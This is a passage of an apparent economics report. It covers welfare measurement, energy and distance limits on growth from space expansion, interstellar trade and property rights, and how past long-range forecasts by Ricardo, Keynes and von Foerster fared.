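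Trammell and Jones avoid comparing goods altogether. They start from the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers accept an extra $1,000 for a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of dying, that value is $10 million. It rises when life gets better, but also when people become so rich that an extra dollar matters less to them. Interest rates help separate the two:

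growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the three numbers for the United States were 6.0, 1 and 4.7 percent a year. Welfare therefore grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold, whereas conventional calculations based on consumption suggest that it roughly doubled. The method includes new goods, health and freedom without anyone having to price them.

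The result is extremely sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, rather than the 1 point they assume, welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even with their preferred numbers, it has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980. An earlier measure by Jones and Peter Klenow, which combined consumption with things like leisure and life expectancy, showed welfare growing by 3 percent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, compared with 2 percent for income (Bunker 2016, *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*). Because the two measures move in opposite directions after 1980, neither is ready to replace GDP yet.

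The choice of measure would matter most if governments wrote it into law. Trammell suggests that governments could agree now on conditional policies, such as a basic income that starts to rise once capital's share of income passes 80 percent. If they tied the payments to GDP growth of 10 percent instead, wages could collapse without the payments ever starting.

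## How far expansion into space can sustain growth

Physics limits growth regardless of who owns the machines or what the owners want. The Sun's power output is nearly constant, and nothing travels faster than light. Forecasters can use these facts to work out how long an economy could keep growing at a given rate, but not how fast it will grow.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies already present space as a way around limits on Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. Only 16,910 satellites were then in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). In its application, SpaceX called the network a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's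 full power", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

SpaceX also asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines. The FCC approved the network on 25 November but set deadlines anyway. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, half the network by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

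The hardware in orbit is still experimental. Ruwitch and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* that Google launched a fridge-sized satellite with AI chips on board on 1 October. The satellite will run experiments for a year. Google has since hired the rocket company Blue Origin to launch larger satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as one data-centre rack, according to Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin* (2026).

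SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues that satellites can use abundant solar energy without taking up land or needing a larger electricity grid, and that the company can add computing power faster in orbit than on the ground. Kiplinger's *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test* adds that sunlight is five times as powerful in space and that there are no neighbours to object. But space has no air to carry heat away from the chips, and the chips would need replacing about every five years. Google's plan depends on much cheaper launches, which Google thinks are possible by 2035 if SpaceX's Starship rocket flies nearly 200 times a year. SpaceX itself warns investors that data centres on Earth might be enough if AI grows more slowly.

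Earth receives nearly 10,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses. SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch up to 100 gigawatts of data centres a year. If solar panels on the ground average 40 watts per square metre over day, night and bad weather, 2,500 square kilometres of them, about the area of Luxembourg, could supply 100 gigawatts. For now, then, moving to orbit would mainly let SpaceX avoid slow permits and slow grid construction, and it would not ease the shortage of chips.

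The plan is also small compared with the whole economy. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, puts humanity's power use at 18,000 gigawatts. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts a year and each satellite lasted five years, the network would level off at 500 gigawatts, about 3 percent of current use. After that, new launches would only replace old satellites, and the network would grow only if SpaceX kept increasing the amount it launched each year.

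### How long the Sun would last

The Sun emits about 2 × 10^13 times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a limit is:

years = ln(limit ÷ current use) / ln(1 + growth rate)

For the whole Sun, the numerator is about 30.6. At 2 percent annual growth, the denominator is 0.0198, which gives about 1,550 years. The table applies the same formula to other rates and limits.

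| Growth in energy use | All sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output | 100 billion Suns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 460 years | 1,550 years | 2,800 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 117 years | 213 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years | 81 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 4 years | 7 years |

The third column is possible in principle, but it would require surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. The last column represents all the stars in the Milky Way, and no economy could meet the dates in it, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

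These dates hardly depend on the exact limit. If the Sun were a thousand times as powerful, growth of 30 percent could continue for only 26 more years. Another source of energy would not help much either. In *The future of growth*, Vinding (2017) quotes Murphy's answer to people who hope fusion will solve the problem: at 2.3 percent growth, any source would have to produce more power than the Sun within 1,400 years.

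The limits in the table barely constrain moderate forecasts, since an economy growing by 2 percent a year would take centuries to reach even the first one. They constrain radical forecasts much more. Growth of 30 percent a year could not last much more than a century without leaving the solar system or getting more output from each unit of energy. Under the same conditions, the monthly doubling in *The Age of Em* could last about four years. Trammell's central guess for peak growth under full automation, a million times today's rate, would multiply the economy 20,000-fold in a year. If energy use grew as fast, it would exceed the Sun's output in just over three years.

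Heat would cause trouble on Earth much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By his formula, using about 330 times as much energy as today would warm the surface by 3°C, and at 30 percent annual growth that would take 22 years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But all the energy from fusion plants, or from power beamed down from orbit, would be added heat. Heat is therefore a better long-term reason to move computers into space than permits are.

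### How fast a frontier can supply resources

Beyond the solar system, distance becomes the limit. Suppose settlers spread out from the Sun in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached everything within a sphere of radius vt, and its volume is:

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

If resources are spread evenly, they grow in proportion to the volume of space settlers can reach. After t years of expansion, that volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 1,000. This rate doesn't depend on the settlers' speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach only a thousandth as much space by any given date as they would at light speed, but their resources would grow by the same percentage.

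The galaxy's shape lowers these rates. Most stars in the Milky Way lie in a disc about 100,000 light years across but only about 1,000 light years thick. A frontier moving at the speed of light would pass the top and bottom of the disc after about 500 years. After that, it would reach new stars almost entirely by spreading outward through the disc, so resources would grow with the square of time instead of the cube, and the growth rate would approach 2/t.

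| Years since departure, at the speed of light | If stars filled space evenly | In a flat galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Once settlers reached the far edge of the Milky Way's disc, growth would almost stop, because the next large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

An economy that starts with unused resources can grow faster than its frontier for a while. To estimate how long expansion can sustain growth, suppose people already use all the Sun's power when the first ships leave at the speed of light. Assume there are 0.004 stars per cubic light year, each as bright as the Sun. The brightness assumption is generous, because most stars are much dimmer.

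If energy use grows by 2 percent a year, the new stars can supply it for about 800 years. After that, the supply grows by only about 0.3 percent a year. If energy use grows by 30 percent a year, demand permanently exceeds supply after about 17 years. If it doubles every year, supply never catches up, because the nearest star is more than four light years away and the economy would need the energy of 18 Suns by the time ships arrived.

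Expansion into space is thus a significant source of growth for a slow economy, but it adds almost nothing to the growth of a very fast one. Vinding cites a similar result for computing by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman. They calculate that no civilisation could keep doubling its processing power every two years for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light. All these figures rest on the assumption that distant stars are as useful as near ones, which ignores the delays that distance would impose on trade.

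### A world economy for every atom

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used a calculation of this kind in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years, it becomes about 3 × 10^70 times as large. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. People would also not have had time to reach most of those atoms.

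Robin Hanson had made the same point assuming faster growth. Vinding calculates from Hanson's figures that if output doubles every 15 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's standard of living after only about 3,000 years.

Karnofsky argued that steady growth has lasted only a few centuries and cannot last for many thousands of years, so people should not treat it as the normal state of the world. He was not trying to forecast the year 10,000. Growth could slow down, speed up until it reached a limit, or end in a collapse.

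This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that steady growth needs no explanation, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred years, because growth of 2 percent throughout this century is compatible with every limit in this section. We also cannot tell from physics whether the fastest growth is still to come. Vinding thinks it may already be over, since the world economy grew by about 6 percent in 1965 and by little more than 3 percent when he wrote, but he also takes seriously Hanson's forecast of a much faster period.

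### Whether value needs matter or energy

The usual reply is that people pay for many things that use little matter or energy. A good song, for example, takes no more power to play than a bad one. Economists use the term "decoupling" for growth that does not need more physical resources. Murphy estimates that world output has grown by about 3 percent a year and energy use by about 2 percent, with the energy needed for each dollar of output falling by about 1 percent a year.

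Murphy then supposes that the supply of energy and materials stops growing when physical goods are still half the economy. If total output keeps growing tenfold every century, their share falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food and fuel become almost free, which he finds absurd because everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of the economy, and that growth must therefore stop.

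Food and fuel would plausibly keep some minimum share of spending, but growth could still continue. Suppose physical goods keep a quarter of spending forever and their quantity never rises, while the quantity of services, adjusted for quality, grows by 2 percent a year. Services make up the other three quarters of spending, so GDP grows by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 percent a year. Physical goods keep their share because they get steadily more expensive relative to services.

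It is harder to tell whether services can keep improving on a fixed supply of energy. Ordinary machines have little room left to become more efficient. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. At 1 percent a year, a threefold improvement takes 110 years.

Computers have far more room to improve than the motors and lamps Murphy uses as examples. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in theory be about 10^40 times as powerful as those in use when he wrote. Improvement on that scale would take about 4,650 years at 2 percent a year, or 350 years at 30 percent. Engineers may never get close to Lloyd's limit, but if computing becomes most of the economy, Murphy's examples are a poor guide to when growth must end.

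A bolder version of the reply is that value depends on how people arrange matter, and the number of possible arrangements is practically unlimited. The board game Go alone has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. Vinding answers that people pay for actual arrangements, such as a film they can watch, not for the number of possible ones. He seems right, though having more possible films makes it more likely that a better one exists. Nobody knows whether films could keep getting better without limit, or whether a human brain could tell the better ones apart.

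Physics does not rule out endless growth in GDP, because GDP is not a physical quantity. If people always valued each year's songs and stories 2 percent more than the last year's, GDP could grow by a factor of 3 × 10^70 over 8,200 years without any increase in energy use, though it is hard to say what such a number would mean.

The reply is much weaker for customers who want more of something physical. Copied minds need hardware and power, and so do owners who want to build as many machines as possible. If the selection argument is right, such owners will eventually hold most of the capital. Limits on energy and distance would then constrain their growth, even if they did not constrain the growth of poets.

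### A rising share for land and natural resources

When an input limits growth, its owners collect a growing share of income as other inputs expand. Owners of natural resources now receive only about 5 percent of world income, but Trammell and Patel presume that their share will rise to 100 percent as technology approaches its final limits and people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

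Suppose machines do all the work, the supply of land and natural resources is fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is 0.5. If resources start with 5 percent of income, the production function from the beginning of this report gives the following:

| Machines | Output | Share of income going to resources | Total income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
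| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 4.8 times |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 0.4 times |

Output can never exceed 20, however many machines people build. Machine owners' income rises at first but ends up lower than it started, much like that of capital owners when labour was the bottleneck. The forecast that capital's share approaches 100 percent may therefore describe only a middle stage, after machines have replaced workers and before resources run short. In the long run, the richest people might be those who own land, minerals and sunlight.

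The forecast depends on the elasticity being below 1. If it were 2, a hundredfold increase in machines would cut the resource share to about half a percent. The share was much larger in the distant past and fell as economies grew. That fall is consistent with an elasticity above 1, but it could also have happened because inventors kept finding ways to get more from each acre, such as fertiliser and tall buildings. In the formula, such inventions work like extra land. They will run out as technology matures, so the share should then rise.

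Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time. In the example, it reaches 34 percent once machines have multiplied tenfold, which takes only nine years if their number grows by 30 percent a year. For the share to stay low during such a boom, inventions would have to raise resource efficiency almost as fast as the number of machines grows. AI might achieve this for a while, but not once efficiency reaches its physical limits.

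Expansion into space would then become the main way to add resources. If new territory increased the supply by 0.3 percent a year, output could grow at about the same rate, and most of the income would go to whoever held the territory.

A high resource share would also make redistribution easier. Unlike the capital tax that Albrecht criticised, a land tax would not reduce the supply of land, and owners cannot move land abroad. But Trammell and Patel note that a land tax cannot take more than the land earns, so at present it could raise only about 5 percent of income. Governments could collect more by including urban land, whose value comes mostly from being near other people. If the resource share rose to 84 percent, as in the example, the same tax could support everyone.

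## Trade, interest and property across space

Territory around another star would enrich an owner on Earth only if something valuable could be sent back, or if people there respected the owner's claim. Interest compensates lenders for waiting, and in theory it would work across light years much as it does between countries. Courts enforce claims on Earth, but they could not do so in the same way at that distance.

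### Whose clock counts

In 1978, the economist Paul Krugman worked out a theory of trade between stars, which he calls "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject" in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010). It is unclear how many years of interest a cargo should bear, because time passes more slowly on a very fast ship than on the planets it travels between.

Suppose a planet called Trantor is 8 light years from Earth and ships travel at 80 percent of the speed of light. A voyage takes ten years by the clocks on either planet, but only six by the clock on board. A merchant from Trantor carries goods to Earth, exchanges them for Earth goods and returns 20 years after leaving, having aged 12. At 5 percent annual interest, the trip would have to bring in 2.65 times what the merchant spent if interest is counted over 20 years, but only 1.8 times if it is counted over 12.

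Krugman's first theorem is that interest costs on a voyage should be calculated using time on the planets' clocks. Instead of buying a cargo, the merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor. By the time the ship returned, the bond would have earned 20 years of interest, however little time had passed on board. The voyage is worthwhile only if it earns at least as much as the bond.

The same holds for a merchant who settles on Earth and never goes home. The merchant could leave the bond on Trantor and sell the claim to someone on Earth who is about to travel there. The buyer will pay based on the bond's value on arrival, so the 20 years of interest still count. If competition drives profits to zero, the price of Earth goods relative to Trantor goods is 2.65 times as high on Trantor as on Earth, even if ships and fuel are free.

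### Why interest rates would match

His second theorem is that competition equalises interest rates on the two planets. Suppose the merchant sells the cargo on Earth, lends the proceeds there for five years, and then ships Earth goods home. The whole venture takes 25 years, in which a bond on Trantor would have grown 3.39-fold. The two voyages multiply the merchant's money by 2.65, so to match the bond, the five years on Earth must multiply it by 1.28, which is 5 percent a year. If Earth's rate were higher, merchants would send more capital there until the rate fell.

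The proof assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly over any period and trade in advance on those forecasts, and that the two planets hardly move relative to each other. It also requires borrowers to repay strangers who arrive decades later, a condition Krugman does not discuss.

The theorem relies heavily on perfect forecasting. Suppose AI unexpectedly raises the return on Earth from 5 to 30 percent. People on Trantor learn of it eight years later, and anything they send takes another ten years to arrive. By then, capital on Earth has grown 112-fold if its owners have reinvested everything, so a shipment from Trantor makes little difference to the interest rate. Investors would have had to send capital ten years before the boom for it to arrive when the boom began. The theorem is sound, but it offers little help when returns change unexpectedly, which is the situation forecasters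 find hardest.

### What ten years in transit costs

Goods in transit earn nothing, so they must sell for enough to cover their original cost plus the interest their owner gave up. The table shows the lowest such price as a multiple of the original cost, excluding the cost of the ship and its fuel.

| Time in transit | Interest at 1% | 5% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.4 |
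| 10 years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 14 | 1,024 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 132 | 250 billion | 10^30 |

The last column is easiest to understand if machines build machines. If capital doubles every year, an owner who ships one machine on a ten-year voyage gives up the 1,024 machines it could have become at home. At that rate, a product that sells for 1,000 times its cost is worth shipping only if the voyage takes no more than about ten years. At 30 percent interest, the limit would be about 26 years.

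Rapid growth at home therefore discourages trade with distant places, though this effect would weaken once the boom ended. If growth fell to the low rates that an expanding frontier can sustain, and patient owners held most of the capital, interest rates might fall to 1 percent a year. At that rate, a century in transit would raise the price of goods less than threefold.

### Trade in information

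Sending information avoids most of the cost. A radio signal reaches Trantor only two years before the ship in the example, but the sender keeps the original, so no capital is tied up on the way. A company that has already designed a better battery for customers on Earth can transmit the design for almost nothing. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, suggests that some of our descendants could travel as radio signals once machines at the destination were ready to receive them, so a settlement could import skilled workers as well as designs.

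Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade* notes that traders could also use signals to arrange a deal before shipping any goods. Negotiation would be slow, because in the example each offer and reply would take 16 years.

Payment is harder. The buyer could transmit other information in return, or credit an account on Trantor that the seller's agent there could spend. But even if the buyer transmits payment as soon as the design arrives, the seller receives it 16 years after sending the design. At 30 percent interest, information worth $1 million when the seller receives it is worth only $15,000 to the seller today. Few people would do research specifically for customers that far away, though they might still sell those customers what they had developed for use at home. The product must also still be useful when it arrives after eight years. Songs probably would be, as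 would observations of nearby stars, but a chip design might be obsolete.

### A race for unclaimed stars

Settlers may still go into space to use resources themselves, even if they cannot profitably send goods home. Selection among savers shifts wealth gradually, but a race for territory can be much harsher because whoever arrives second may get nothing.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a race to colonise space. Settlers send out probes, which he calls seeds. A seed lands near a star or another rich source of materials, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. The first to arrive keeps the place, because nobody can enforce a claim to it in advance. Colonies differ in what they value, and each passes its values on to the colonies it founds.

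Suppose one group spends all its resources on expansion and advances at an average of 50 percent of the speed of light, while another reserves a little for comfort and advances at 49 percent. The second group gets 50,000 light years from home about 2,000 years after the first and finds every good star already settled. After enough generations, only people who behave like the first group remain at the frontier, whatever most people wanted at the start.

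In Hanson's model, even the survivors of this race hardly multiply. If a colony launched 1,000 probes and ten of them founded new colonies, its descendants could launch sooner or fly faster, losing more probes but pulling ahead. Their rivals would have to do the same, and the process would stop only when an average of one probe per colony survived. Each colony would then use up only the most accessible resources of its star. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Frontier settlers would ignore resources that took too long to develop and spend little on luxuries.

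The model also predicts that settlers would wait to leave until growth at home starts to slow, because waiting while the economy grows rapidly lets them launch many more probes. Interest discourages shipping goods for the same reason. If this is right, the fastest growth would come before most expansion beyond the solar system rather than result from it.

The forecast depends on many rounds of competition. Hanson assumes that probes cannot reliably cross a million light years in one voyage, so they must stop often to build new ones. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in response that if probes could travel very long distances without stopping, there would be few generations and selection might have much less effect. Hanson gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

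Hanson's later essay is also less bleak about the region behind the frontier. Colonists who left even a tiny fraction of their resources to people willing to stay would fall only slightly behind in the race, and those people could slowly fill the abandoned stars. He thinks settled systems could defend themselves against invaders with few resources. Most settled space might then belong to the descendants of those who stayed, and we could learn little about what those descendants wanted by studying the race.

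### What enforceable ownership would change

Secure claims to distant stars would remove the reason to hurry there. Accelerating a kilogram to 99 percent of the speed of light takes 4.7 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90 percent. On a voyage of 100 light years, the extra energy gets a ship there about ten years earlier. Someone racing for an unclaimed star might willingly use that energy to arrive sooner. An owner whose claim everyone respected would probably send fewer, slower ships and keep the energy for something else.

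The racers could in principle agree to divide the stars and share the resources they would otherwise burn in the race. In the online discussion *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, one participant considers a destructive race unlikely for this reason, and expects few of the negotiators to want expansion for its own sake. Another replies that each negotiator could still gain a larger share by burning more resources. Both can be right, because an agreement that benefits everyone must still be enforced against anyone who breaks it.

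Hanson thinks such protection would be possible only for a limited time. While the home economy is growing and inventing quickly, it can send better ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once technology stops improving, the home economy can no longer catch people who left early and travel near the speed of light. An agreement would therefore have to be in force before the first fast probes left.

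### Who may own what in space today

Existing law provides little basis for property rights in space. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, calls the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 the backbone of international space law, but judges the present system ill-equipped for the growth in space activity. The treaty forbids countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

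According to the think tank Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers disagree about whether this binds only governments or private owners too, and whether it covers materials already removed. Supporters of mining often compare space to the high seas, which no country owns, though fishing crews own what they catch. Common Wealth responds that until recently the usual reading ruled out ownership of both land and resources, because private property needs a state to guarantee it.

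The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have adopted the fishing interpretation and license companies to extract space resources, whereas Russia and China defend space as common property (The Guardian, 2025). In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small samples of lunar soil from four companies, saying it wanted to set a precedent for such ownership. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that stronger property rights and related measures could double private investment in space within eight years. Secure property does encourage investment, but the administration was assessing its own policy, and The Guardian could find no viable business in selling space resources on Earth.

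Ownership of extracted material does not settle who may use a site. A company that fills a useful orbit with satellites, or puts its equipment around the best deposit of lunar ice, keeps others out without owning the site. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and argues that a country with a large but temporary lead in AI could make it permanent by occupying most of the solar system before others caught up. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the new resources, especially if its rivals saw what was happening.

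Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse are less worried about a permanent monopoly. In their summary on Forethought's *Our research* page, they estimate about an 85 percent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead, and about a 5 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage. They distinguish occupying scarce sites from using force, such as destroying rivals' rockets at launch with weapons in orbit.

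Governments may even have reasons to make conflict more likely. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) examines why governments subsidise technology that their companies could use to seize resources, although international law makes the governments liable for the damage. In its model, a government whose companies pose a greater threat can demand better terms in the treaty that eventually bans such seizures.

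### Capital beyond the tax collector

Trammell and Patel mention outer space, along with international waters, as a place where capital could one day operate outside any country's jurisdiction. This would undermine the worldwide capital tax they recommend, since even an agreement among all governments on Earth might not cover that capital.

For now, capital in orbit is still subject to law. As *Influencing United Nations Space Governance* explains, the Outer Space Treaty makes countries responsible for authorising and supervising private operators registered with them. A company could register in a country with low taxes, as shipowners do, but it would still have owners and customers on Earth. If an orbital data centre sells computing to a bank in Paris, France can tax the purchase. Governments also control launch sites and could block launches of replacement chips.

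Governments would lose most of their influence over a space industry that supplied itself. Robot factories that built more factories from asteroid material would need no parts from Earth and might sell nothing there for decades. A government could tax the owner on the factories' estimated value while the owner lived within its borders. If AI systems owned the factories, or the human owner moved away, the government would have to send a spacecraft to collect the tax.

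### Contracts across light years

Beyond the solar system, even a government willing to use force would usually act too late. Traders could still punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, but that threat also weakens with distance.

Suppose Earth and a distant settlement send each other research results every year. Each spends 1 unit of resources on what it sends and gains 3 units from what it receives. If one side starts sending worthless results, the other notices only when they arrive, and its last useful results take just as long to come back. Over a distance of d light years, the cheat therefore saves 1 unit a year for 2d years and only then loses the net gain of 2 units a year. Cheating pays if

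(1 + interest rate)^(2d) > 3

In this example, with interest at 5 percent, the threat of ending the exchange deters both sides from cheating up to a distance of about 11 light years. At 30 percent, the limit falls to 2 light years, about half the distance to the nearest star. More patient traders could cooperate over longer distances, but even at 1 percent the limit is only 55 light years.

The example assumes that the receiver can tell useful results from worthless ones. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor describe a case in which the receiver may not be able to check. Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote resources to something that Andy values, and in return Andy runs digital copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. From a distance, computers running Earl's copies may look the same as computers doing something else. Even if Earl found out that Andy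 had cheated, he would already have kept his side of the bargain for two million years.

Delaney and Taylor propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", which would enforce a short list of rules wherever the probe settled. It would stop settlers from seizing others' territory, wasting resources in a race, creating vast suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It would also have to put a copy of itself on every probe they launched. Traders could ask the nightwatchman at the other end to monitor and enforce a contract, which would provide the reliable borrowers that Krugman's proof requires.

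The system would need to be extraordinarily reliable. With a nightwatchman at each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for each would mean about 100 failures. If the nightwatchmen were all identical, one hidden flaw could disable them all. Delaney and Taylor also worry about locking in bad rules permanently and about the surveillance involved. They would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules.

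Enforcing property claims would also not settle who should own the stars. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which people receive claims to galaxies and can sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that people who are already rich would end up buying most of the claims, much as a few Russians gained control of state companies after the government gave citizens tradable vouchers in the 1990s. It suggests banning such sales, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years now and deciding about more distant regions later. *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would survive at all. Allocating space in stages looks more sensible than a single permanent allocation, because nobody can yet enforce a claim to the distant regions.

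### One economy or several

A single economy seems possible within the solar system. A signal reaches Mars in at most about 22 minutes and Neptune in about four hours, and Krugman treats trade between planets as ordinary international trade. At an annual interest rate of 30 percent, six months in transit adds 14 percent to the price of goods, and many products could still sell at that price. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, the economist David Friedman argued that the space economy would be closely tied to Earth's if space travel were cheap, but could develop independently if it were expensive.

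Delaney and Taylor cite the observation that past empires held together politically with messages that took up to about three months to arrive, as between England and Australia in the age of sail. A radio signal travels a quarter of a light year in three months. The planets of the solar system are all well within that distance of each other, but the nearest star is 17 times that distance away.

AI could shrink the limit considerably. For an AI system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, three months of subjective time pass in a little over two hours. If holding a government together depends on subjective time, the limit falls between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. Faster economic growth has a similar effect. When the economy doubles every month, waiting two years for the first shipment from a mine in the outer solar system forgoes about as much interest as waiting 480 years at 3.5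 percent a year.

Settlements around different stars would probably have separate economies that exchanged information. Each would have its own wages, prices and interest rates, because cargo would arrive too slowly to bring them into line. The economies might still closely resemble one another if copies of the same AI ran them, since copies can follow a common plan without exchanging messages as long as they remain alike over the centuries. In that case, a forecaster would learn more about a distant settlement from the instructions its AI left with than from any price on Earth.

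## How past long-range economic forecasts fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AGI or settlements around other stars, but people have made long-range economic forecasts for two centuries, and some are now old enough to check. The five below are better evidence of how such forecasts fail than of how often they fail, because they became famous partly for being striking.

### Ricardo's machine

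David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, at first believed that machines benefited everyone. He withdrew this view in a chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

He argued from a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, enough to replace their wages and leave a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual profit, he has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000. He is no worse off, but his demand for labour has fallen by 58 percent.

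Ricardo argued that workers lose if a machine reduces the total output of goods, but he expected owners to save part of their gains and eventually hire more people. He thought demand for labour would keep growing in the long run, though more slowly than capital. These are weaker claims than the prediction Imas attributed to him on Patel's podcast, that everybody would become unemployed.

He was right about the jobs that existed at the time. The Stone Center (2026) reports that weavers gained at first, when machines made thread cheap, and then lost when weaving was mechanized too. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, find that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. According to Diplomatic Courier, the economy created too few other well-paid jobs until railways began to grow rapidly in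 the 1830s. Hundreds of thousands of people kept weaving by hand while their pay fell by more than half.

The gloomier forecast that people now attribute to Ricardo, lasting mass unemployment, was wrong. Imas notes that the share of Americans of prime working age who have jobs is higher than at any time except around 2000. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) offers an explanation. Before industrialization, land was scarce and the population could grow, so extra people lowered the value of each worker's labour. Afterwards, technology and capital grew much faster than the number of workers, and output in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. Ricardo expected capital to outgrow labour, but when it did, labour became the bottleneck instead of becoming redundant. A forecaster who relied on the old relation between income and population would have missed this structural break.

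### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He also thought people might work only 15 hours a week. He relied mostly on compound interest, by which something that grows 2 percent a year becomes about seven times as large in 100 years.

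In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced economies would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and suggested that people might then work 15 hours a week. Income per person in Britain and the United States has already risen by an amount within that range. This happened even though Keynes had assumed that there would be no important wars or population growth, and both assumptions failed. But American private-sector employees still work about 34 hours a week on average.

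The two predictions were harder to combine than they look. Suppose people work 48 hours a week and output per hour rises eightfold over a century. They become eight times as rich if they keep the same hours, but only 2.5 times as rich if they cut their week to 15 hours. To be four times as rich on 15 hours, they would need output per hour to rise almost 13-fold.

People mostly chose more income over more leisure. Keynes thought that needs such as food could be satisfied, although he recognised that the desire to outdo others might have no limit. He also gave little attention to goods that nobody had invented yet, the same mistake that Trammell's Mongolian economist made. His arithmetic for what the economy could produce was sound, but his assumption about how much people would want was wrong. Forecasts about the relational sector depend on the same kind of assumption, so his error is a reason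 for caution about them.

### The curve that reached infinity

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula for the world's population in the journal *Science*:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The predicted population therefore doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. Starting in 1960, it doubles by 1993, again by 2010 and again by 2018. It doubles infinitely many times before the final date, when the formula divides by zero.

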